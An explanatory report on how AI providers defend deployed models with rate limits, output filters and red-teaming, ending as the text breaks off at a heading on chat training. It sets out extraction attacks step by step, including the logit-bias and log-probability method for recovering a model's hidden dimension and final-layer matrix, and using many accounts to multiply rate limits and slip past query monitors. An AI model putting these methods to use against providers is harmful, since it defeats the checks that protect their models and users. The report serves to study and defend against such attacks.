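# Rate limits, output filters and red-teaming as defences against extraction and misuse of deployed AI models

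## What can be taken from a deployed model, and how the three defences work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their AI models on their own computers and sell access to them. A business customer usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's program send requests and receive answers. The company keeps the model itself, but every answer reveals a little about it, and some answers help people do things the company forbids. Providers use three main defences. A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, one account may use in a given time. An output filter blocks, shortens or changes a model's answer before it reaches the user. Red-teaming is attacking the system with the provider's permission to find weaknesses before hostile users do.

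### What crosses the interface

A request consists of text, often with images or files attached, and some settings. The response is mostly text, though OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, also lists extras that a customer can ask for.

The most important extra is a set of probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them:

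P(v) = exp(ℓ_v / T) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u / T)

Here ℓ_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a setting that makes the draw more or less random. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) compared several services in *Beyond Indistinguishability* and found that Gemini and GPT-4 returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, Microsoft's Azure version of the OpenAI interface returned them for the top five, and Claude and GPT-5 returned none. All except GPT-5 let the customer adjust how the model draws the next token.

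The customer never sees the model's training data, its internal calculations or its parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers set during training. Most providers now also hide the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers can get a summary of the trace and a count of its hidden tokens, and they pay for those tokens. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on most recent models. Both companies can also send the customer an encrypted copy of the trace, which only the provider should be able to read. The customer's program sends this copy back on the next turn so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

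### What is at risk

The most valuable thing that can be taken from a deployed model is its parameters. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the file that holds a leading model's parameters is probably several terabytes. Anyone who has that file can run and modify the model without having paid to train it. Stealing the whole file takes a break-in or an insider, but ordinary queries can recover some of the parameters. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, report that researchers have already recovered parts of production language models this way. Recovering a model's parameters, or copying its behaviour, through ordinary queries is called model extraction.

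Training data can leak because models memorise some of it and can reproduce passages word for word. Liu, Evans and Xiong mention emails, code snippets and long stretches of prose. The people harmed are often those who wrote the emails or own the copyright, rather than the provider or the customer.

Copying a model's behaviour usually means distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, to pack what a large model had learned into a smaller one. The practice is routine and mostly respectable. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to make them faster and cheaper. Academics distil commercial models for research, and companies mostly tolerate this as long as the result does not compete with them.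 With today's language models, distillation often means prompting one model to write text and then training another on that text.

Adversarial distillation is distillation of a company's model without permission and against its terms. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that the copier can use standard fine-tuning tools and does not need to know the teacher's architecture. It also describes a 2023 project that trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-3.5, and produced a student that followed instructions about as well as its teacher. But the student learns from finished text, usually without the logits, and the copier gets none of the teacher's parameters. In Toner's view, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but cannot steal a model wholesale.

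Reasoning traces are at risk mainly because they make good training material. Unlike a bare answer, a trace shows the student model how to reach the conclusion. Anthropic encrypts its traces to hinder distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillation is often carried out through thousands of fake accounts.

People can also use a deployed model to get help with harmful acts. Toner's examples of misuse include cyberattacks, scams and sexual material involving children. Providers train models to refuse such requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Someone copying a model wants tens of thousands of answers, each harmless on its own, while someone seeking dangerous instructions may need only one, so a cap on volume hinders copying far more.

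### Rate limits and the token bucket

OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its machines. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives much the same reasons and names the method, the token-bucket algorithm, which comes from network engineering. Its "tokens" are easier to think of as permits, because they are unrelated to the pieces of words that are also called tokens.

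Each account has a bucket that holds at most B permits and gains new ones at a steady rate r until it is full. Each request uses one permit. If less than one permit is left, the request fails and the API returns an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example with network packets, in which the bucket holds four permits, starts full and gains one every three milliseconds. If a packet arrives every millisecond, the first five get through, but the sixth finds only two-thirds of a permit and does not comply with the limit. This design allows short bursts while limiting the average request rate.

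It also gives a hard upper bound. During any period of length T, an account can start with at most B permits and gain at most rT more, so it can make at most

B + rT

requests. Over a long period the burst size hardly matters and the refill rate decides nearly everything. With k accounts the bound becomes k(B + rT), since each account has a bucket of its own.

On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5. If the bucket holds one minute's worth of requests (B = 4,000), one account could make 4,000 + 4,000 × 60 = 244,000 requests in an hour, and fifty accounts could make 12.2 million. Anthropic also limits output to 400,000 tokens a minute, which is the tighter limit when answers average more than 100 tokens. If they average 500 tokens, an account gets 800 answers a minute. With a bucket of 800, that comes to 48,800 answers in an hour for one account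 and 2.44 million for fifty.

At that speed, a single account takes a little over an hour to collect 52,000 answers, as many as the LLaMA-7B student needed. Per-minute limits are too loose to prevent a small distillation job, and providers could hardly tighten them enough, because plenty of honest customers process documents in bulk. Anthropic has a separate service for bulk processing, which accepts batches of up to 100,000 requests.

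The $500 monthly spending cap on the same tier limits copying more than the rate limit does. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, ignoring the cost of input, $500 buys 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The rate limit alone would allow about 35 million answers in thirty days at the maximum rate, so the cap cuts the number a copier can collect by a factor of roughly 350. The 52,000 answers would still fit within the cap, since they cost about $260.

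The remaining variable is k, the number of accounts. Both companies set limits for a whole organisation, so giving colleagues extra logins doesn't raise the limit. Registering as fifty apparently unrelated organisations multiplies it by fifty, and the copying campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 used thousands of accounts. Anthropic may start a new account on a tier with lower limits, which rise as the account builds up a history, and its "ramp limit" restricts how fast any organisation's usage can grow from one minute to the next. These measures make an attack slower and more expensive, but attackers can still multiply their limit by adding accounts until the provider works out that the accounts belong together.

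### Three kinds of output filter

The bluntest filter removes a field from the API's response. A provider can stop returning token probabilities, or return the reasoning field empty. This applies to every user, so it doesn't depend on judging who is honest, and no one can talk their way into an exception. The drawback is that customers with a good use for the field lose it too. Removing a field also protects very little if users can get the same information another way, such as by having the model repeat its reasoning in the answer. For that reason, several Claude models may refuse requests to repeat their reasoning, with the label "reasoning_extraction" on the refusal.

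A second method compares the text of an answer with a list of forbidden phrases or an index of documents that the model should not reproduce. Exact matching is fast, and an engineer can see why it blocked an answer, but it fails as soon as one word changes. Approximate matching measures the distance between the answer and each protected text, for instance by how many word sequences they share, and counts anything closer than a chosen cut-off as a match. A looser cut-off catches more light rewording, but also more innocent quotation and stock phrases. Liu, Evans and Xiong make the same distinction between exact and approximate matches when they define extraction of training data.

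The third method uses a classifier, a model that sorts requests, answers or accounts into allowed and suspicious. It produces a score, and the provider sets the threshold above which the system intervenes. A classifier can respond to meaning, so it may recognise dangerous instructions in wording that no list contains. It also flags some legitimate items and misses some harmful ones, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a defence wrongly flags.

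A single request often shows no sign of an attempt to copy the model, because extraction queries draw on ordinary material, such as encyclopaedia-style text or medical questions, as Liu, Guo and Dong note. Their detector therefore examines queries in batches of 1,500. It turns each query into a vector, a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together, and compares the batch with past traffic that the provider trusts. It adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within the trusted batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is near zero if both batches come from the same kind of user. The threshold is set by comparing trusted batches with each other, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. This kind of monitor flags traffic for the provider to examine and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

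### Repeated attempts and red-teaming

Any filter that relies on judgement will let something through occasionally. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a filter stops 999 attempts in 1,000, then p = 0.001. A thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. At 800 answers a minute, three thousand attempts take less than four minutes. As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts to reach 95%. Filters lower p and rate limits lower n. While the product np is small, it roughly equals the attacker's chance of success, so halving either p or n has about the same effect.

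Liu, Evans and Xiong build on this idea with a security measure for memorised text, borrowed from cryptography. They write the average number of attempts an attacker needs, 1/p, as a power of two, and the exponent is the passage's protection in bits. A passage that takes about a thousand attempts has roughly ten bits. A passage memorised so firmly that the model's first choice is always the correct token has zero bits, because the first attempt succeeds.

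The formula depends on the attempts being independent, and often they are not. If the software always picks the likeliest token, sending the same request a hundred times will normally produce the same answer each time, so the hundred requests count as one attempt. Averages can mislead too. If a filter always fails on one forbidden question in a hundred and never fails on the others, its average failure rate is 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of success after a hundred tries at a question picked at random. The true chance stays at 1% however long the attacker keeps trying. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from refusals and their later attempts may be better. Liu, Evans and Xiong account for this by defining p as the chance of success of the best single attempt anyone could make at a given passage. They prove that no strategy of n attempts, however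 adaptive, can then have a higher chance of success than the formula gives. A provider can also limit the number of attempts, for example by closing an account after its tenth suspicious request. The number of requests an attacker can make before being stopped or running out of money is the query budget.

Red-teaming is a way to find out what p is, and in particular whether some trick brings it close to one. Engineers design rate limits and filters against the attacks they have thought of, so a red team is paid to look for others, under rules agreed beforehand. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists. The engineers can reproduce it and, after a repair, check that the same attack no longer works.

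A red team's failure to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose a flaw works once in about 3,300 attempts (p = 0.0003) and the testers make 1,000 independent attempts. They will miss it with probability 0.9997^1000, or 74%. Attackers who make 10,000 attempts between them will find it with probability 95%. A well-run test can miss such a flaw because the public is much larger than any red team and has more time. No number of failed attempts reduces the estimate of p to zero.

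Even that calculation is too favourable, because it assumes that the testers use the same methods as the attackers. A thousand failures with one method limit how often that method is likely to work, but they don't limit the success rate of other methods. Earlier measurements of memorisation had a similar problem. Liu, Evans and Xiong found that most of them generated text with a single fixed setting, and many tried each passage only once, although the best setting differs from passage to passage, so the measured risk was too low. The value of a clean red-team report depends on the team's skill, time and access, and the report applies only to the system as it was when tested. Replacing the model or retraining the filter means repeating some of the work.

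### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

The other calculation concerns the people a defence flags by mistake. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 50 (0.05%) belong to a copying campaign. Khilar (2026) uses the same figures in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* to show how rare colluding accounts would be on a production service. Suppose also that the provider's monitor matches the headline results of Liu, Guo and Dong, whose monitor caught 100% of pure attack traffic and wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate traffic.

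The monitor flags all 50 attackers. It also flags 0.3% of the other 99,950 accounts, which is about 300. Of 350 flagged accounts, 300 are innocent, or 86%. In general, if a share π of accounts are attackers, the monitor catches a share d of them, and f is the false positive rate, then the share of flagged accounts that really are attackers is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.05% and d = 100%, the result depends on f like this:

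| False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,998 | 1% |
| 0.3% | 300 | 14% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 83% |

For even half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of attackers.

The example assumes favourable conditions for the monitor. Liu, Guo and Dong measured their rates on batches of 1,500 queries, and many accounts never send that many. When attack queries made up only 5% of a batch, detection fell from 100% to 59%. Khilar later tried the same statistic on logs of real chatbot conversations, using weekly windows that each covered many accounts. The threshold was meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, but 11.6% of the windows that contained no attack triggered an alarm.

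The mistakes also don't fall on customers at random. Khilar simulated honest groups running a standard set of school maths problems through a model from three or ten accounts, as a firm might when deciding which model to buy. Khilar's own monitor flagged them in 79–80% of weeks, as often as it flagged distillation. The two look the same from the queries alone. A provider that closed every flagged account would lose some of its most serious prospective customers. Toner describes this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping a product easy to use.

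The sensible response is to treat a flag as a reason to look further. If a second check clears 99% of the innocent accounts and none of the attackers, the 300 false flags fall to 3, and 50 of the remaining 53 accounts are attackers. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. The firm testing models will look suspicious to any check that examines its questions, so the second check has to use other evidence, such as payment or network details. Khilar also found query monitoring much stronger when a provider had already linked some of the accounts by such means.

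All of this assumes that the provider knows its false positive rate, and low rates are hard to measure. One of Khilar's tests produced no false alarms in 960 windows of clean traffic. The windows came from only 24 different weeks, and users in the same week share the same homework deadlines and news, so Khilar counts only 24 independent observations. By the repeated-attempts formula, a true rate of 12% would have about a 5% chance of producing no alarms in 24 observations, so the test can only rule out rates above about 12%. If all 960 windows were independent, the same result would suggest a rate below about 0.3%.

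## Model parameters recovered from the numbers an API returned

In 2016 the models behind most commercial prediction services were small. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the specialist firm BigML let a customer upload a table of data, trained a model on it and answered queries about new cases, often for a fraction of a cent each. Google and BigML also let the customer charge other people to use the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a paying user could copy many of these models outright. The services returned a precise confidence score with each prediction, and each score gave the user an equation in the model's parameters.

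### Solving for a small model

The simplest case is logistic regression, which every one of those services supported. The model takes d numbers about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Anyone who sees p can reverse the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The buyer chose x and the service returned p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. Inputs picked at random almost always meet that condition.

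A buyer can recover all three parameters of a logistic regression model with two inputs by making three queries. For example, the API might return probabilities of 0.2689, 0.7311 and 0.0180 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Inverting the logistic function turns these into −1, 1 and −4. The first number is the intercept, β, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −3.

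Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts to stand in for victims' models. Copying the logistic regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, the average copy would have cost about two cents. The size of the training set did not affect the cost of copying a model.

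Larger models took more queries. On Amazon, copying a classifier that told ten handwritten digits apart took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The 2,225 parameters of a small neural network could not be solved for directly, but 11,125 queries and numerical optimisation produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. Decision trees have no smooth formula to solve, so the researchers used the confidence score to identify the branch that a case had followed, and mapped a BigML credit-risk tree in 1,150 queries.

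The obvious fix was to return the predicted label without the score. The buyer then has to search for the points where the label flips, which took about 2,050 queries on average for the linear models. That was fifty times as many as before, but it still cost only about a dollar. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places didn't slow the attack on multiclass models at all. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it was still far more effective than working from labels. In the loan example, rounding to two decimals turns the score of 0.0180 into 0.02, and the buyer recovers a weight of about −2.9 instead of −3.

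### Why a language model's scores have low rank

Nobody can copy a modern language model this way, because it has billions of parameters, its layers are non-linear, and its inputs are words, which an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts. Most researchers in the field say that for years they considered precise extraction impractical for large models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing part of a production language model*, avoided these obstacles by targeting only the final layer.

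Most of a language model's work goes into turning the prompt into a fairly short list of numbers, the hidden vector g. Its length, h, is the model's hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies that vector by a large matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is the list of logits:

ℓ = W g

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, h. A model resembling GPT-3.5 Turbo might plausibly have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Each response would then contain 100,000 scores computed from only 4,096 numbers.

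A toy model shows what follows from this. It has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Three prompts give the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), and the model computes these logits:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 |

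Suppose an attacker sees only the last three columns. The column for prompt 3 is the column for prompt 2 minus the column for prompt 1. Any further prompt would give another mixture of the same two columns, because the hidden vectors have only two entries. The number of independent columns in a table is its rank, so the rank here stays at two however many responses the attacker collects. In symbols, if the columns of H are the hidden vectors, the stacked responses are Q = W H, and the rank of Q cannot exceed h.

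Real tables are too big to check by eye, and rounding errors blur the pattern. Singular value decomposition deals with both problems. It writes the table as

Q = U Σ Vᵀ

where Σ holds a list of strengths, called singular values, and U and V hold the patterns they belong to. The number of singular values above zero is the rank. For the toy table they are 9.37, 5.84 and 0. With real responses the last ones are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker sorts them by size and looks for the place where they suddenly drop.

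The drop sometimes falls slightly away from the true hidden dimension. When Carlini and colleagues tried the method on open models, they found the correct dimension for LLaMA 7B (4,096) and LLaMA 65B (8,192), but they found 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden dimension is 768. Eleven of its directions were too faint to detect at the usual numerical precision, but they appeared when the researchers ran the model at a higher precision.

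The same decomposition gives the matrix, or nearly. Keep the h largest singular values and multiply both sides of the equation by V:

U Σ = Q V = W (H V) = W A

The attacker can compute the left side. The right side is W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix A. The toy example needs no decomposition, because the columns for prompts 1 and 2 already equal W times a two-by-two matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know those vectors and therefore cannot divide them out to recover W.

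Carlini and colleagues prove that W cannot be recovered exactly from a standard transformer's outputs, however many queries the attacker makes, because different values of W can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling every entry of W and changing the earlier layers to halve every hidden vector would leave the model's answers unchanged. They can cut the uncertainty roughly in half with a slower method, which they demonstrated on a 14-million-parameter model, but its running time grows with the sixth power of h. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, W has about 410 million entries and A about 17 million, so the attacker learns most of the information in the layer but cannot determine any individual entry.

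### Getting full scores out of a restricted API

No production API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities ("logprobs") of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens before the model picked its next token. Developers use this setting to ban a word or to restrict answers to a fixed set of choices.

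Each feature was harmless alone, but together they let a customer choose which tokens appeared in the top five and read their log-probabilities. A log-probability is the token's logit minus a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary, so all the values in one response were shifted by the same unknown amount. The attacker could keep the model's natural first choice in the list and subtract its log-probability from another token's. This cancelled the shift and left the difference between the two logits plus a bias the attacker had chosen. Differences are enough because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the model's output.

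The reference took up one place, so each query revealed four scores, and a vocabulary of 100,000 required 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries than recovering W, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more than h tokens on slightly more than h prompts. In the toy example, three tokens and three prompts would be enough.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five models.

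| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right, and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the two older models, Ada and Babbage, the recovered matrix matched the real one with a typical error below 0.0007, after the researchers corrected for the unknown transformation between them. The researchers did not run the full attack on the newer models, to protect the parameters. The estimate of under $2,000 in the paper's abstract is for the "instruct" version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the chat version would have cost four times as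 much.

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer. They present the result as the first extraction of precise information from a deployed transformer. They see no obvious way to extend it to the next layer, because their argument no longer holds after even one non-linear step. Someone who wants a working copy of a model would still do better to train a new one on the original's text answers.

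### The leak as a way to audit providers

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported the same flaw, found independently at about the same time. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 full sets of scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggested a model width in that range. Designers usually choose a power of two, so the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted responses had inflated the count. From that width, they guessed that the model had roughly seven billion active parameters, the usual size for such a model, but warned that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

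That chain of inference is much weaker than the measurement it starts from. The drop in the singular values is data, but the power of two is a convention, and the parameter count is based on other companies' usual practices. Carlini and colleagues had the hidden dimension of two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions confirmed but withheld the numbers, so readers cannot use one paper to check the other.

Finlayson and colleagues focused more on how customers could use the leak. All of a model's possible responses lie in one h-dimensional slice of the much larger space of conceivable scores. They call this slice the model's image. Different models almost never share an image, so it works as a signature. To test this, they took a response from one saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and compared it with the images of several other versions, including those saved immediately before and after it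 in training. The response lay only in the image of the version that had produced it.

A customer who had recorded a provider's image could therefore notice unannounced changes. If the scores for a prompt change but the image does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained an earlier part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the final layer. The same check could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, though a little extra training could disguise the model.

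Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm and that providers had no need to change their APIs. They argued that a hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor build a better model, and that customers otherwise have to take a provider's word for what they are buying. The argument is fair for the dimension but less convincing for the image, because they also found that once someone knows the image, the scores of about h tokens determine all the others. In the toy example, C is always A + B, D is always 2A − B and E is always 2B − A, so two scores give all five. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that this cuts the queries needed for each new response from 25,000 to about 800. One person could pay for the image and publish it, and everyone else could then collect full scores with far fewer queries. Full scores are useful for distillation and for reconstructing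 hidden prompts. In 2025 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* used the same low-dimensional structure to improve recovery of hidden prompts, which can contain private instructions from the business that deployed the model.

### Defences, and what OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues wrote in a blog post that they had known the mathematics since 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs then in use. They built a working version in November and warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

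Both companies restricted the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities. OpenAI kept both features but separated them. A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that the bias still steered what the model wrote but no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that at about the same time the list of returned tokens had grown from five to twenty. Customers therefore received more log-probabilities after the fix, but could no longer choose which tokens the numbers described.

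Carlini and colleagues had considered several other defences:

- Removing logit bias altogether, or replacing it with a list of banned tokens, stops the attack. It also takes a useful tool away from honest developers, although a list of banned tokens would keep some of its uses.
- Tightening the two features without separating them fails. Even if the API returned one log-probability and allowed only two values of bias, the researchers could still recover scores, at one query per score and with much less precision.
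- Adding random noise to the logits makes the recovered matrix less accurate, but it makes the scores less useful to everyone else too. The small errors that come from storing a model in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers are not enough. The attack found the dimension of LLaMA 7B just as easily after that compression.
- Changing the model itself could work, for instance by putting a non-linear step inside the final layer. A provider could also pad W with fake dimensions, and the researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide this way. The non-linear step makes the model less efficient, and the padding hides only the width.

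They also considered rate limits, which turned out to be awkward to apply. An attacker needs at least h scores for each prompt, so a provider could cap the number of biased queries that anyone may send about the same prompt. The cap would have to be the same for models of every size, or it would reveal h, and the provider would have to remember every query. An attacker could also split the queries about one prompt among fifty accounts. To catch that, the provider would have to pool all its customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

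An ordinary cap on requests also does little to prevent this kind of extraction. Measuring Ada's hidden dimension took fewer than two million queries. Anthropic allows some customers of Claude Opus 5.5 to make 4,000 requests a minute, and at that rate one account could send two million in a little over eight hours. Recovering the full matrix of GPT-3.5 Turbo would take up to 400 million queries, which one account could send in 69 days and fifty accounts could send in 33 hours.

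The change of interface worked better because it reduced what an attacker could learn from each query, which extra accounts cannot restore. Before the change, a query revealed four scores to about 23 bits of precision each, or 92 bits in total. Without log-probabilities, the attacker sees only which token the model wrote. If the bias setting covers 300 tokens, that token reveals at most about 8.2 bits. The best attack that Carlini and colleagues devised for this setting needed 3.7 queries to learn one score to 18 bits, or about 5 bits per query, which is nearly twenty times less than before the change. To get the same effect from a rate limit, a provider would have to cut every customer's allowance to a twentieth, and an attacker could undo that by opening twenty accounts.

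Still, the repair made the attack more expensive without preventing it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the cost rose about tenfold, which would take the estimate for the instruct model from $2,000 to $20,000, an amount that a company that wanted the matrix could pay. Finlayson and colleagues add that an attacker who already had the image would pay much less for each further set of scores. They considered removing logit bias the only effective change to the API. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

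### Numerical precision from twenty log-probabilities

Separating the two features still left log-probabilities available. In 2026, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that a single response with twenty log-probabilities reveals the number format in which a model produces its logits, even without logit bias. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the 2024 attack.

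Computers store fractions to a limited number of binary digits. The common format FP32 keeps 23 digits after the leading one, while BF16, which is faster and takes half the memory, keeps seven. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 values are almost 0.008 apart, so logits in that format sit on a coarse grid. The API subtracts a constant from all the logits in a response and reports the resulting log-probabilities in FP32, which shifts them all off the grid by the same amount.

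In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the first three log-probabilities are about −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding 3.1374 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which are all exact BF16 values. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values and the first logit must be one of them, so the program has at most 65,536 shifts to test. It rejects any shift that turns any of the other nineteen log-probabilities into a number BF16 cannot represent. If any shift remains, the numbers fit the format. The program tries the coarsest format first, and the whole search takes milliseconds.

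Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 100 prompts for each of ten models. The results indicated FP32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models, and BF16 for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Nearly all prompts for a given model gave the same result; GPT-4o was the least consistent, at 97 of 100. By a simple calculation, the chance that twenty BF16 numbers would all fit a coarser 8-bit grid is about one in 10^30, yet this happened on three of the 100 GPT-4o prompts. The calculation assumes that logits are equally likely to fall anywhere on the grid, but large logits lie further apart and fit a coarser grid far more easily.

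The FP32 results are less reliable than the BF16 ones because the program also reports FP32 when no other format fits. It would report FP32 for a provider that stored its logits in BF16 and then rescaled them in FP32, or for one that used an unusual format of its own. The method also covers only the logits, and other parts of the model may use different formats.

The researchers acknowledge that this leak is small. A competitor might learn something from it about how OpenAI runs its models. A customer could also use it to detect that a provider had quietly switched to cheaper arithmetic, the sort of check Finlayson and colleagues had in mind. Adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities stops the leak completely.

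### What current APIs still return

Providers have mostly gone further than adding noise. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic still returns log-probabilities, and they attribute this to the known attacks.

Google withdrew log-probabilities erratically. In the days of Gemini 1.5, it limited how many requests per day could return them. A developer in the thread *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the limit after three calls and called the feature unusable. A cap that tight would stop any extraction, but it differs very little from removing the field. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced the official launch of log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. That October, users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that they had stopped working on the Gemini 2.5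 series, though the older 2.0 Flash still returned them. The users could find no announcement of the change. The same thing later happened to previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In 2026, J_Kvt asked in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that the API was working as intended and that Google no longer returned log-probabilities for 3.x models.

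According to an OpenAI help page, the company still offers logit bias in 2026, with the same range of −100 to 100, on the models that support it. The slower attack, which uses only the model's choice of token, remains possible in principle on those models.

Providers have removed log-probabilities from their newest models, though customers and auditors have legitimate uses for them. Developers used them to measure how sure a model was of a classification, and several on Google's forum had built projects around them. Auditors can use them to detect unannounced changes to a model. In 2026 *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* described a cheap way to do this by requesting a single token at regular intervals and running a simple statistical test on the average log-probabilities. Existing audits cost too much to run that often on so many services.

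## Training data recovered from ChatGPT in 2023

Removing log-probabilities from an API does little to protect training data, because memorised passages appear in the text of the answers. A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. For most text, learning grammar, facts and style improves its predictions. No general rule predicts a stranger's phone number or a random web address, so the model gets those right only by storing them.

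### Why models memorise some passages

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large model can memorise some of its training text even if it barely overfits. Overfitting is when a model does much better on its training text than on new text. Before 2020, most researchers linked memorisation to overfitting and thought that large models memorised very little. OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average error only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text, but some training passages were extreme exceptions to this average.

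Researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and looked for text that was much more predictable to GPT-2 than to a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program. This comparison helped exclude text that is easy for all of them to predict, such as a repeated phrase. If only GPT-2 could easily predict a fax number, the number was probably in its training data. They picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web and had OpenAI check them against the training data. This confirmed 604 memorised passages, of which 46 named people in text other than news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. All the memorised text had been on the public web, though some had since been taken down.

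Repetition and model size made the most difference to what GPT-2 reproduced. One page in the training data listed the same Reddit links many times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times on the page but missed those that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none unless the researchers supplied part of the link.

The context given in the prompt also affected how much memorised text a model reproduced. GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi when the prompt had little context and 824 when it had more. A failed attempt to extract a passage is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

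### How chat training hid the memorised text

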